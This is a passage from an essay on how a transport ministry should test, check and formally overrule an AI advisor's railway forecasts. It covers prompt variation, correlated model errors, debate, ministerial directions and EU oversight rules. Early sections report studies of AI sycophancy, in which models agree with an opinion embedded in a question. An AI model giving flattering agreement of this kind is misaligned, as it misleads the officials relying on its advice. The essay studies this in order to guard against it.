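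Answers also vary from run to run, so one run of each version is not enough. If runs typically differ from their average by 10 points, two single answers will often differ by about 14 points by chance. Averaging ten runs of each version cuts that gap to between 4 and 5 points. Extra runs reduce only this random variation. If the model makes the same mistake about railways in every run, averaging will not remove it.

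Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured sycophancy by comparing models' responses to opposite wordings, then used the same idea to reduce it. They had models consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. This cut sycophancy to nearly zero in the six models they tested, and the models still responded to real evidence. Instructing a model not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired.

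When officials' question to an AI advisor contains an opinion, the advisor's agreement is weak evidence that the opinion is right, however the opinion got there. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), a study of advice on dementia care, warns that such agreement may only be sycophancy. A ministry that asks how to proceed with its plan will probably get a good list of next steps, which it can easily mistake for approval.

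### Test the advisor on old railways

None of the checks so far shows whether the advisor is any good at forecasting railways like this one. To find out, the ministry can give it the planning files of ten old lines, without their names or results, and compare its forecasts with what happened.

After the warning, the ministry was 59% confident that the advisor was reliable. Ten old lines can greatly change that confidence and, with it, the ministry's estimate of the risk.

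| Old lines the advisor gets right | Confidence that it is reliable | Chance that the new line will fail |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 98% | 49% |
| 8 of 10 | 86% | 45% |
| 7 of 10 | 41% | 27% |
| 6 of 10 | 7% | 13% |

The ministry should pause if the risk is above 20%, so the test would change its decision only if the advisor got at least four of the ten lines wrong. Working this out in advance helps, because an official who sees three mistakes in ten may feel that the advisor has been discredited, even though pausing is still sensible.

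The main difficulty is that the model's training data may include how the old lines turned out. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. He flagged 27% as probably leaked, because all three models were right and more than 95% sure. Without those questions, the models' error scores were about a third worse. Human forecasters also did worse on the remaining questions, so some of the flagged ones were surely just easy. The models' true skill therefore probably lies between their scores with and without the flagged questions.

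The ministry can avoid much of this by choosing lines whose results appeared after the model's training ended. It can also use unpublished files if it removes any later report that reveals the outcome. But a perfect score on old suburban lines would still be weak evidence of the model's accuracy on a line that crosses a mountain range.

### Ask a second model

Asking another company's model takes minutes. Suppose the second model has the same record as the first, the ministry doubts it equally, and it also predicts failure. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the second warning is new evidence. Such a model predicts failure for 82% of failing lines and 18% of sound ones, so its warning multiplies the odds of failure by 82/18, or about 4.6. The odds were 82 to 162 after the first warning and are now about 2.3 to 1, a 70% chance that the line will fail.

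If the second model repeats the first one's mistakes, its answer would have been the same whether or not the line was sound, so the ministry has learned nothing and should keep its estimate at 34%. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

| How the second model relates to the first | Chance of failure if it agrees | Chance of failure if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 70% | 10% |
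| Gives the first model's answer half the time, otherwise unrelated | 44% | 10% |
| Always gives the first model's answer | 34% | Never happens |

If the second model copies half of its answers from the first, its agreement raises the estimate by 10 points instead of 36. Its disagreement still changes the estimate as much as it would without copying, because copied answers always match the first model's.

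Models seem to share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap was larger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A ministry that buys the two best models may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but voting gave no way to tell which one. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and human students would also have clustered on those.

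For forecasts, the best-known figure is much weaker evidence that models share mistakes than it seems. Spiro reports that three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and calls the models a single oracle "with noise". But he defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The models' errors would be correlated just because each question's outcome is the same for all of them. If half of the events happened, two programs that each picked a random number between 0 and 1 as their forecast would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The same study's finding that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, is better evidence.

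The ministry can use the old railway files it has already prepared to measure how often the two models make mistakes on the same lines. If each model is wrong about 10 lines in 100, unrelated mistakes would coincide on about one line. If they coincide on eight, the second opinion is worth very little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more careful version of this method. It has each model answer every question five times, then compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with how often other models do so on the same question. This accounts for questions where a particular wrong answer is common among models in general.

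Two models will also agree if officials give them the same bad passenger count, so the second model should find its own data where it can. People tend to overlook such overlap. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025), Alex Moehring, who studied fact-checkers and radiologists working with AI, says both groups fail to account for how much of the AI's information they already have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes this neglect in a theory where advice is valuable only for what it adds to the person's knowledge.

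### Let two models argue

The ministry could have the two models debate instead of counting their answers. One would argue that the line will fail and the other that it will succeed, and an official would judge. Ideally, each model would expose the other's mistakes, so the judge wouldn't have to find them alone.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) found that debate helped human judges but not weaker AI models. This is a reason for the ministry to have a person rather than a cheaper model judge the debate.

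Debate is less clearly useful for a decision about a railway. A debater can expose an invented statistic because the judge can look it up, but the judge can't look up how many passengers there will be in 2040. The judge may then side with the more persuasive debater, much as persuasive reasons seem to have swayed the MIT Solve volunteers. The judge also shouldn't be someone who announced the route, because a long debate is even easier to misread than the simple figures in the Danish experiment.

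### Ask people who don't know which answer is wanted

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, but they can visit the site and may know things that no model has read. Their opinion is most useful if they don't know what the ministry hopes to hear. The line's own planners are therefore unsuitable, for the same reason that McCone should not have relied on the people running the Vietnam policy.

A ministry can't easily hide which project its minister favours once the minister has announced it on television. It could hire reviewers abroad, change the place names, and mix the file with files on several other lines. Another organisation could commission the review, so that the reviewers can't tell whether their client supports the line. The reviewers should write down their own forecast before they see the advisor's, because otherwise they may only adjust the advisor's number slightly.

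Reviewers might also ask a chatbot, in which case the ministry pays thousands of dollars for another answer from the same model. Spiro looked for signs of this on the forecasting site Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards the models' later answers, but he could explain this by people and models both getting closer to the truth. The study would have missed a small effect, and it covered only ChatGPT's first months. The ministry should now ask reviewers which models they used.

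### How checking turns into shopping

All of these checks are reasonable, but an official who wants to reject a forecast can use any of them to do it. Suppose that each of six independent checks has a 15% chance of finding an apparent fault in a sound forecast. If the official runs them in turn and stops at the first fault, the chance of finding one is 62%. The official will then report a real check with a real result to the minister, without mentioning that they would have kept looking if that check had found no fault.

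Checking only unwelcome forecasts introduces bias, even if every check is honest. Suppose the advisor is wrong about 20 lines, with 10 false alarms and 10 false reassurances, and a review corrects eight mistakes in ten. If the ministry reviews only the alarms, the mistakes fall from 20 to 12, but ten of those 12 are false reassurances, which favour building. Reviewing every forecast would leave two false alarms and two false reassurances.

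People can easily accept a convenient answer without examining it. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers. They could read an explanation of why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. Many chose not to, and they were most likely to skip it when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid. The experiment did not compare welcome with unwelcome ratings, but a planner whose career depends on the line has a similar reason not to look closely at good news.

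The ministry can prevent most of this by choosing the checks before it asks for the forecast. It might choose three wordings with ten runs each, ten old lines, one named second model and two outside reviewers. It would also write down which results would make it build, pause or cancel. Then it has to run every check, using the same version of the advisor throughout, and report all the results. An official who thinks of another check afterwards may run it, but should say it was added later and explain what prompted it.

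Some welcome forecasts have to go through the same checks. Reviewing all of them would be expensive, so the ministry could choose one in four at random. In the example with 20 mistakes, this would correct about two of the ten false reassurances. The ministry could also estimate how many remained among the unchecked forecasts, and start reviewing every welcome forecast if the number was large.

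## Who may overrule the advisor, and what should they record?

After all these checks, the minister may still want to build a line that the advisor predicts will fail. The advisor has the better record, and overruling accurate systems has often made results worse. These facts would justify removing the minister's power to overrule the advisor only if whoever is most often right should decide.

### Does being right give anyone the right to decide?

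In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund examines the case for *epistocracy*, or government by those who know best. Its supporters argue that some political decisions really are better than others, that some people are better at recognising them, and that those people should therefore rule. Estlund is willing to grant that some people know better, but denies that this entitles them to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a dietitian may know better than you what you should eat without having the right to decide what you eat.

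Estlund thinks power over people needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view among them. Rule by experts fails this test, because people can reasonably suspect that the experts have biases that outweigh their knowledge. If only graduates could vote, for example, the voters might understand economics better but care less about people who left school at 16. Objectors don't have to prove this bias, because the burden of proof is on whoever claims the power.

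Citizens could have similar suspicions about an AI advisor, since a company built it and paid strangers to rate its answers. A good record on old railways eases some of these suspicions, and few human candidates for wise ruler could offer one. But the record only covers whether those lines paid for themselves, not whether the government was right to build them.

John Danaher applies the worry to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. He argues that people must be able to take part in public decisions and understand them, and that relying on algorithms they can't follow threatens both, even if the decisions are good. A family whose house stands in the path of the line can argue with a minister's reasons, but it can't do much with the answer that a model recommended the route. Few citizens understood the ministry's old traffic model either,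 but a minister had to defend the decisions based on it and could lose office over them.

A legislature can delegate a decision without contradicting either argument. Legislatures let central banks set interest rates, and they could let a flood-warning system close a railway bridge without asking anyone. The system's authority would come from a law that the legislature can repeal, and its accuracy would only be a reason for passing that law. Delegation is easiest to defend when everyone agrees on the aim, such as keeping trains off a flooded bridge. People disagree about which regions deserve a railway, so that decision should stay with someone they can vote out.

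### What an election can't settle

HM Treasury's *The Simplification and Agency of Government*, a letter sent to all UK ministers in September 2026, says their choices should be "informed always by the best possible advice" but made by those whom voters elected to choose. This describes a minister's right to reject a recommendation well. It doesn't help with a finding, because voters can decide that a poor region deserves a railway but not how many passengers will use it.

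The minister may dispute the forecast itself, and may be right. John Denham, a British cabinet minister, said in 2010 that there was no point in having a democracy if ministers couldn't judge that civil servants were wrong. But a minister who judges that a passenger forecast is wrong needs evidence about passengers, which winning an election doesn't provide.

Facts and values are harder to separate than this suggests. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because how much evidence they should demand before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. An advisor that answers only "the line will fail" has in effect decided for the minister how much evidence is enough. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability and leave others to decide what to do about it. The ministry should follow Jeffrey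 and ask for a probability. It should also define failure before it asks, because counting only money is itself a value judgement.

### What does the ministry owe the people affected?

A leader with the authority to decide can still wrong people by deciding badly. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan imagines jurors who convict a defendant without paying attention to the evidence. They wrong the defendant even if the court appointed them properly, because people are entitled to a competent decision when their liberty is at stake.

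Brennan directs his argument at ignorant voters, but it seems stronger against a minister who ignores a reliable forecast. Some families will lose their homes to the line and taxpayers will cover its losses, and neither group can opt out. If the minister never considered the forecast, these families and taxpayers have much the same complaint as the defendant, even if the line happens to succeed.

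This argument is the best reply to the view that elected leaders may treat advice however they like, but it supports only a duty to consider the finding properly, not a duty to obey it. Competent jurors, for example, can listen to an expert witness and still disbelieve him for a good reason.

In the *Bradley* case of 2008, England's Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to a minister who had rejected an ombudsman's findings about misleading official leaflets on pensions. It held that the minister could reject such findings but needed cogent reasons, and that simply preferring another view was not enough. An AI advisor lacks an ombudsman's legal status, but a ministry could adopt the same standard voluntarily.

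### How British ministers overrule their officials

The top civil servant in a British government department is normally also its *accounting officer*, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* tells accounting officers to test major projects against four standards. The spending must be lawful and within budget (*regularity*), meet the standards of conduct Parliament expects (*propriety*), and offer good *value for money*, and the department must be able to deliver the project on time with the resources it has (*feasibility*).

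If a project fails one of these tests, the official first looks for a way to fix it. If there is none and the minister still wants to proceed, the official must ask for a written order, called a *ministerial direction*. The official then obeys it "without further ado" and sends the papers to the public auditor, the Treasury and two parliamentary committees. The department also publishes the request and the direction, unless the public interest requires secrecy. The minister becomes responsible for the decision, but a direction can't make an unlawful act lawful.

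One such direction concerned northern England's 30-year-old Pacer trains. In February 2015 the transport secretary, Patrick McLoughlin, wanted the next operator of the region's rail franchise to replace them. His accounting officer, Philip Rutnam, wrote that this looked like poor value for money. Rail Technology Magazine's *McLoughlin overrules officials who called Pacer replacement ‘poor value’* (2015) quotes his estimate of a benefit-cost ratio of 0.35 over 30 years, or about 35 pence of benefits for each pound spent. He also objected that such precise requirements would leave bidders less flexibility, according to the Department for Transport's *Pacer vehicles withdrawal* (2015).

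McLoughlin replied that there were wider issues, which he accepted were outside his official's remit. *Ministers overrule civil service on Northern rail plan* (Johnstone, 2015) quotes him as writing that the "uncomfortable and low quality vehicles" did not fit the government's vision of growth and prosperity in the north. The Institute for Government's *One direction* says this political judgement was entirely proper for a minister to make, because the rules on public spending don't count commuters' comfort.

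That seems right about comfort. But whether new trains would make the north more prosperous is partly a question of fact, and the reasons Johnstone quotes include no estimate of the growth McLoughlin expected. Without one, nobody could later check whether he was right.

Ministers issued 104 directions between 1990 and April 2024, for sums from £500 for air travel to tens of billions of pounds. *Ministerial Directions*, the government's list, contains none from 2011 to 2014. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* counts seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, most of them to support businesses during the pandemic.

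The low numbers may mean that the procedure works. Durrant writes in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* that ministers normally look for another option when officials warn them about poor value. But the numbers may also be low because officials are keeping quiet. The National Audit Office concluded in *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* (2016) that accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because doing so could damage their careers. Some large projects with clear value-for-money problems had gone ahead without a direction, including the health service's national IT programme. In the same year, the transport department's top official learned that he was causing "frustration" in the prime minister's office. He had insisted on a direction before putting more public money into London's Garden Bridge, which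 was never built.

In 2016 the National Audit Office found that written assessments against the four standards were neither well known nor well used. The Treasury now requires one for every project in the government's major projects portfolio, and the department must publish a summary. An official who has doubts about such a project must therefore either write them down or sign an assessment that leaves them out.

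An objection can also be narrow, so a ministry that rejects an AI forecast should say exactly which part it rejects. In February 2026 the prime minister wanted to approve a severance package for the departing head of the civil service. Little (2026), in *Letter from Cat Little CB Civil Service Chief Operating Officer*, assessed the payment against each standard separately and was satisfied that it was regular and feasible. She still asked for a direction, and the prime minister gave it.

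### Companies, diplomats and budget forecasters

British listed companies follow a looser rule, known as "comply or explain". A company can depart from a provision of the UK Corporate Governance Code, such as the nine-year limit on a chair's service, if it explains why in its annual report. Its shareholders then judge the explanation. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud followed 245 companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance increased over the period, but companies that did not comply often gave standard explanations. A minister could likewise give the same reason for every override, such as "wider strategic considerations".

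The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971 to protect people who disagree with policy. Diplomats can send a message to the department's policy planning staff, who are supposed to give a substantive reply, and the rules forbid reprisals. In most years only a handful have used the channel. In July 2021, 23 diplomats at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that Afghan forces could collapse soon after the American withdrawal. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, read their message and replied, and the Afghan government fell about a month later. The channel got their warning to the top, which the O-ring engineers had no way of doing, but it didn't require Blinken to record what he expected to happen.

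The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility is a better model for separating findings from decisions. Since 2010 this independent body has written the official forecasts of growth and public borrowing. The government can disagree with a forecast if it explains why to Parliament, but it can't edit it. Chancellors have generally adopted the office's figures.

In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced the largest tax cuts in half a century without a forecast, although the Office for Budget Responsibility had offered to prepare one. The cost of government borrowing jumped, and the government reversed most of the cuts within weeks. A law passed in 2024 requires an assessment of any measure costing at least 1% of national income, except in emergencies, whether or not the chancellor wants one.

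### What the EU requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act has rules on overriding AI only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, credit decisions and policing. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation.

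None of this applies yet. National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but that an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force six days earlier. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Article 14 would probably never apply to the transport ministry's advisor, because the Act's infrastructure category covers safety components, not profit forecasts.

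Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies of this kind for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do the overseeing the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supposedly supervises it, and that official takes the blame if something goes wrong.

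The evidence on overrides mostly supports Green. But a tenth of the bail judges did better than their tool, so some people can oversee a system, though the ability is uncommon.

Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since people can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act concentrates on developers and does not adequately address other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people use the system. An overseer with two minutes per case will probably rely on the machine even if its developer has explained the danger well.

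Green would require an institution to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before it adopts a system. A democratic body would then review and approve the plan. The transport ministry could produce such evidence by giving its officials 20 old railway files, in half of which the advisor's forecast turned out wrong. If the officials reject the good forecasts as often as the bad ones, their oversight adds nothing.

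Article 14 also mentions people who rely too much on a machine, but not people who dismiss a correct output because they dislike it. It lets overseers override an output without giving a reason.

### Agreeing on a method before anyone knows its results

Lukas Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, a list of ways to prepare for advanced AI, suggests winning support for AI-based methods behind a "veil of ignorance", before anyone knows which side of a controversy they will favour. People confident in their opinions expect a good method to confirm them, so both sides may agree to give it weight. Once the results are known, the losing side has a reason to deny that the method is reliable.

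For the ministry, this would mean that the planners, the finance ministry and perhaps the opposition agree on a test before the advisor sees the new line. They might agree that if the advisor gets eight of ten old lines right, its conclusion about the new one should be considered. Anyone who signed this agreement would look foolish if they later called the whole approach unscientific.

The veil is only partial, though. Planners know that large projects tend to disappoint, so they may guess that an honest advisor will reach conclusions that hurt their case, and argue for a test that it will fail. People can also break their promises. The parties may agree on a poor method, so they need a way to reopen the agreement. They could allow this when new evidence about the method emerges, such as a leak of the old results into the model's training data, but not when somebody simply dislikes an answer.

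Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) recommends minimal censorship of AI-produced research, whether formal or informal. Informal censorship is the more likely problem in a ministry, because an official can leave a forecast out of the minister's folder without anyone banning it. The ministry could require officials to include the forecast's original wording and number with any summary they write. This rule would also have prevented edits like those in the public version of the Iraq estimate.

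Finnveden also proposes a non-partisan government body that would either use AI to advise on policy or check whether other departments' AI systems are neutral and honest. He compares it to the US Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in the 1970s to depend less on the president's budget staff. He cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed that the office had issued credible forecasts about both parties' bills, and none disagreed.

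A reviewing body would be especially useful to the transport ministry, which can't credibly assess its own work. Unlike the outside assessors who now work inside AI companies, it would examine what officials ask a model and what they do with the answers. But whoever appoints its leaders can influence it. In an essay, Forethought suggests having many institutions with different political affiliations check the same claims, so that most people trust at least one of them. It also warns that laws against false statements by AI could become a political weapon, and so could a single official judge of neutrality.

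### A recorded override for the rail line

These procedures have most of what a good override procedure needs. Ministerial directions record who made the decision and why, and the Office for Budget Responsibility produces its forecast outside the government's control. But none of them requires the person who overrules the advice to predict what will happen instead. Without that prediction, it is hard to tell later whether the override was a good decision.

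In a *recorded override*, a named person overrules the advisor in writing, giving reasons and a prediction that others can later check. If the advisor recommended pausing construction and the minister wanted to continue, the record could fit on a page.

| Entry | What the ministry writes |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the probability that the line's income will not cover its yearly costs in 2040? |
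| Finding as received | 60%. Main forecast: 5 million journeys and a loss of $55 million a year |
| Recommendation as received | Pause construction for a review |
| Decision | Continue construction |
| Disputed fact | Homes near the stations by 2040: the advisor expects 20,000, the minister 45,000 |
| Evidence | Written commitments from two housebuilders. The advisor's answer stayed at 60% after officials added them to the file |
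| Disputed value | The minister considers the region's connection worth $3 billion even if the line loses money |
| Decider | The transport minister, by name |
| Decider's probability of failure | 10% before reading the finding, 30% afterwards |
| Early test | Homes with planning permission by December 2028: the advisor expects 12,000, the minister 30,000 |
| Money set aside | $55 million a year from the opening |
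| Review | 1 December 2028, by the national auditor |

The argument about housing can't justify the decision by itself, because the minister's own estimate of 30% is still above the 20% at which the ministry should pause. But if the connection is worth $3 billion regardless, a failed line costs a net $2 billion instead of $5 billion. Since a pause costs $1 billion, the threshold rises to 50%. Continuing is then reasonable at the minister's 30%, but not at the advisor's 60%.

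The minister should therefore record both reasons for this override. A minister who told Parliament only that the region deserved a railway would be hiding that the decision also relies on housebuilders building more homes than the advisor forecast, and the ministry would have no reason to check planning permissions in 2028. If the number of homes is then close to the advisor's forecast, the minister should either stop the work or explain what else has changed.

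The final result will be less informative than people expect, because either outcome could easily happen by chance. If the line fails, the minister's 30% forecast of failure gets a Brier score of 0.98 and the advisor's 60% gets 0.32 (lower is better). If it succeeds, the minister gets 0.18 and the advisor 0.72. The ministry will learn more by collecting the early tests from all its overrides, so each record should contain at least one prediction that the ministry can check within a few years.

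The minister shouldn't fill in every entry alone. The reviewing body or the ministry's chief analyst should copy the advisor's finding into the record, since the person who wants to reject it may be tempted to paraphrase. The analyst could also add an independent probability beside the minister's. Junior officials shouldn't be allowed to set aside a finding on a flagship project, because they might do so by not forwarding it. For routine forecasts, such as next month's passenger numbers, the ministry could let officials override the advisor if their earlier overrides have turned out well. In a company, a named executive would decide, or the board for the largest decisions.

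### Keep the model unchanged until the decision

The ministry should keep the same model and standing instructions from when officials ask the question until the minister signs the record. Otherwise, it could keep changing the advisor until it got an answer it accepted, and the record would be worth little. The record should identify the model, the standing instructions, and the documents the advisor read.

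Suppose a ministry replaces its advisor with a new version whenever the advisor predicts that a project will fail. The version in use will never have predicted a failure, and officials could truthfully tell the minister so. Each replacement might also have had a plausible technical reason.

The rule still allows officials to give the advisor new facts. If a new passenger count arrives, they should add it to the file, ask again and record both answers. They should also be free to replace a model that has a serious fault, such as a security flaw. Someone other than the minister should approve the replacement, and the ministry should ask the old and new versions the same question if it can do so safely. If the new version's answer is more favourable, the record should include both answers and the reason for the replacement.

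The ministry will need its supplier's help to keep using the same version of the advisor, because developers update and retire models on their own schedules, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The contract should guarantee access to a fixed version until the decision, and preferably until the review. After the decision the ministry can change the advisor as it likes, though it should test the new version on the old railway cases before relying on it.

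### What could go wrong?

A minister can reject advice in writing quickly. Rutnam sent his letter about the Pacer trains on 26 February 2015, and the government had published McLoughlin's direction by the next day. Ministers also issued 19 directions in the first year of the pandemic. HM Treasury's letter to ministers describes consultation as having become an "industry of dither and delay", and they might feel the same about a twelve-line form. Most of the delay comes from the checks, so the ministry should require the full procedure only for decisions above a certain cost. In an emergency, the minister could write down a reason and a probability at once and complete the rest within a month.

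A more serious danger is that ministers will stop overruling the advisor even when they should. A minister who wrongly overrides it leaves a signed document, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the machine. Suppose that a wrong override does three times as much damage to a minister's career as following bad advice. If q is the chance that the advisor is wrong, the expected damage is 3(1 − q) from overriding and q from following, so a self-interested minister will override only when q is above 75%. If both mistakes harm the public equally, ministers should override whenever q is above 50%.

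The ministry can reduce this imbalance by keeping the same record, including a name and a prediction, when the minister accepts the advice. Auditors should then judge ministers on all their decisions together, and on what they could have known at the time. It is a lot to expect newspapers and opposition parties to do the same. Officials might also learn to object to everything to protect themselves, and ministers would then sign directions routinely and nobody would read them.

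Some decisions have to stay secret. In Britain, the auditor and the committees still get the papers on a confidential direction, and the accounting officer has to estimate when publication will be possible. But outsiders can't tell how often ministers use this exception. When a member of Parliament asked whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024, Murray (2026), in *Ministerial Powers*, replied for the Treasury that the government does not publish this information. It could at least publish the number of confidential directions each year. A ministry could also publish a digital fingerprint of a sealed record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the text.

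If a written warning would create work and embarrassment, officials may think it safer not to consult the advisor, or to try the question first on a private account. Kwarteng, for example, did without a forecast. The ministry should therefore have to consult the advisor at fixed points, such as before it approves the business case and before it signs the main contract. This won't stop officials from trying questions privately first, but it will ensure that at least one answer is on file.

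Finally, leaders can ignore the rules. In 2017, after hundreds of diplomats signed a dissent message against President Trump's travel ban, the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or leave. The dismissals of 2025 also showed that officials who deliver unwelcome findings can lose their posts. A form can't protect anyone from a leader who controls everyone who enforces it, so copies should go to bodies the leader doesn't control, such as a parliamentary committee and the national auditor. Parliament could also make railway contracts above $1 billion invalid without a completed record. Contractors and their banks would then want to see the record before work started, even if the minister was reluctant to write one.
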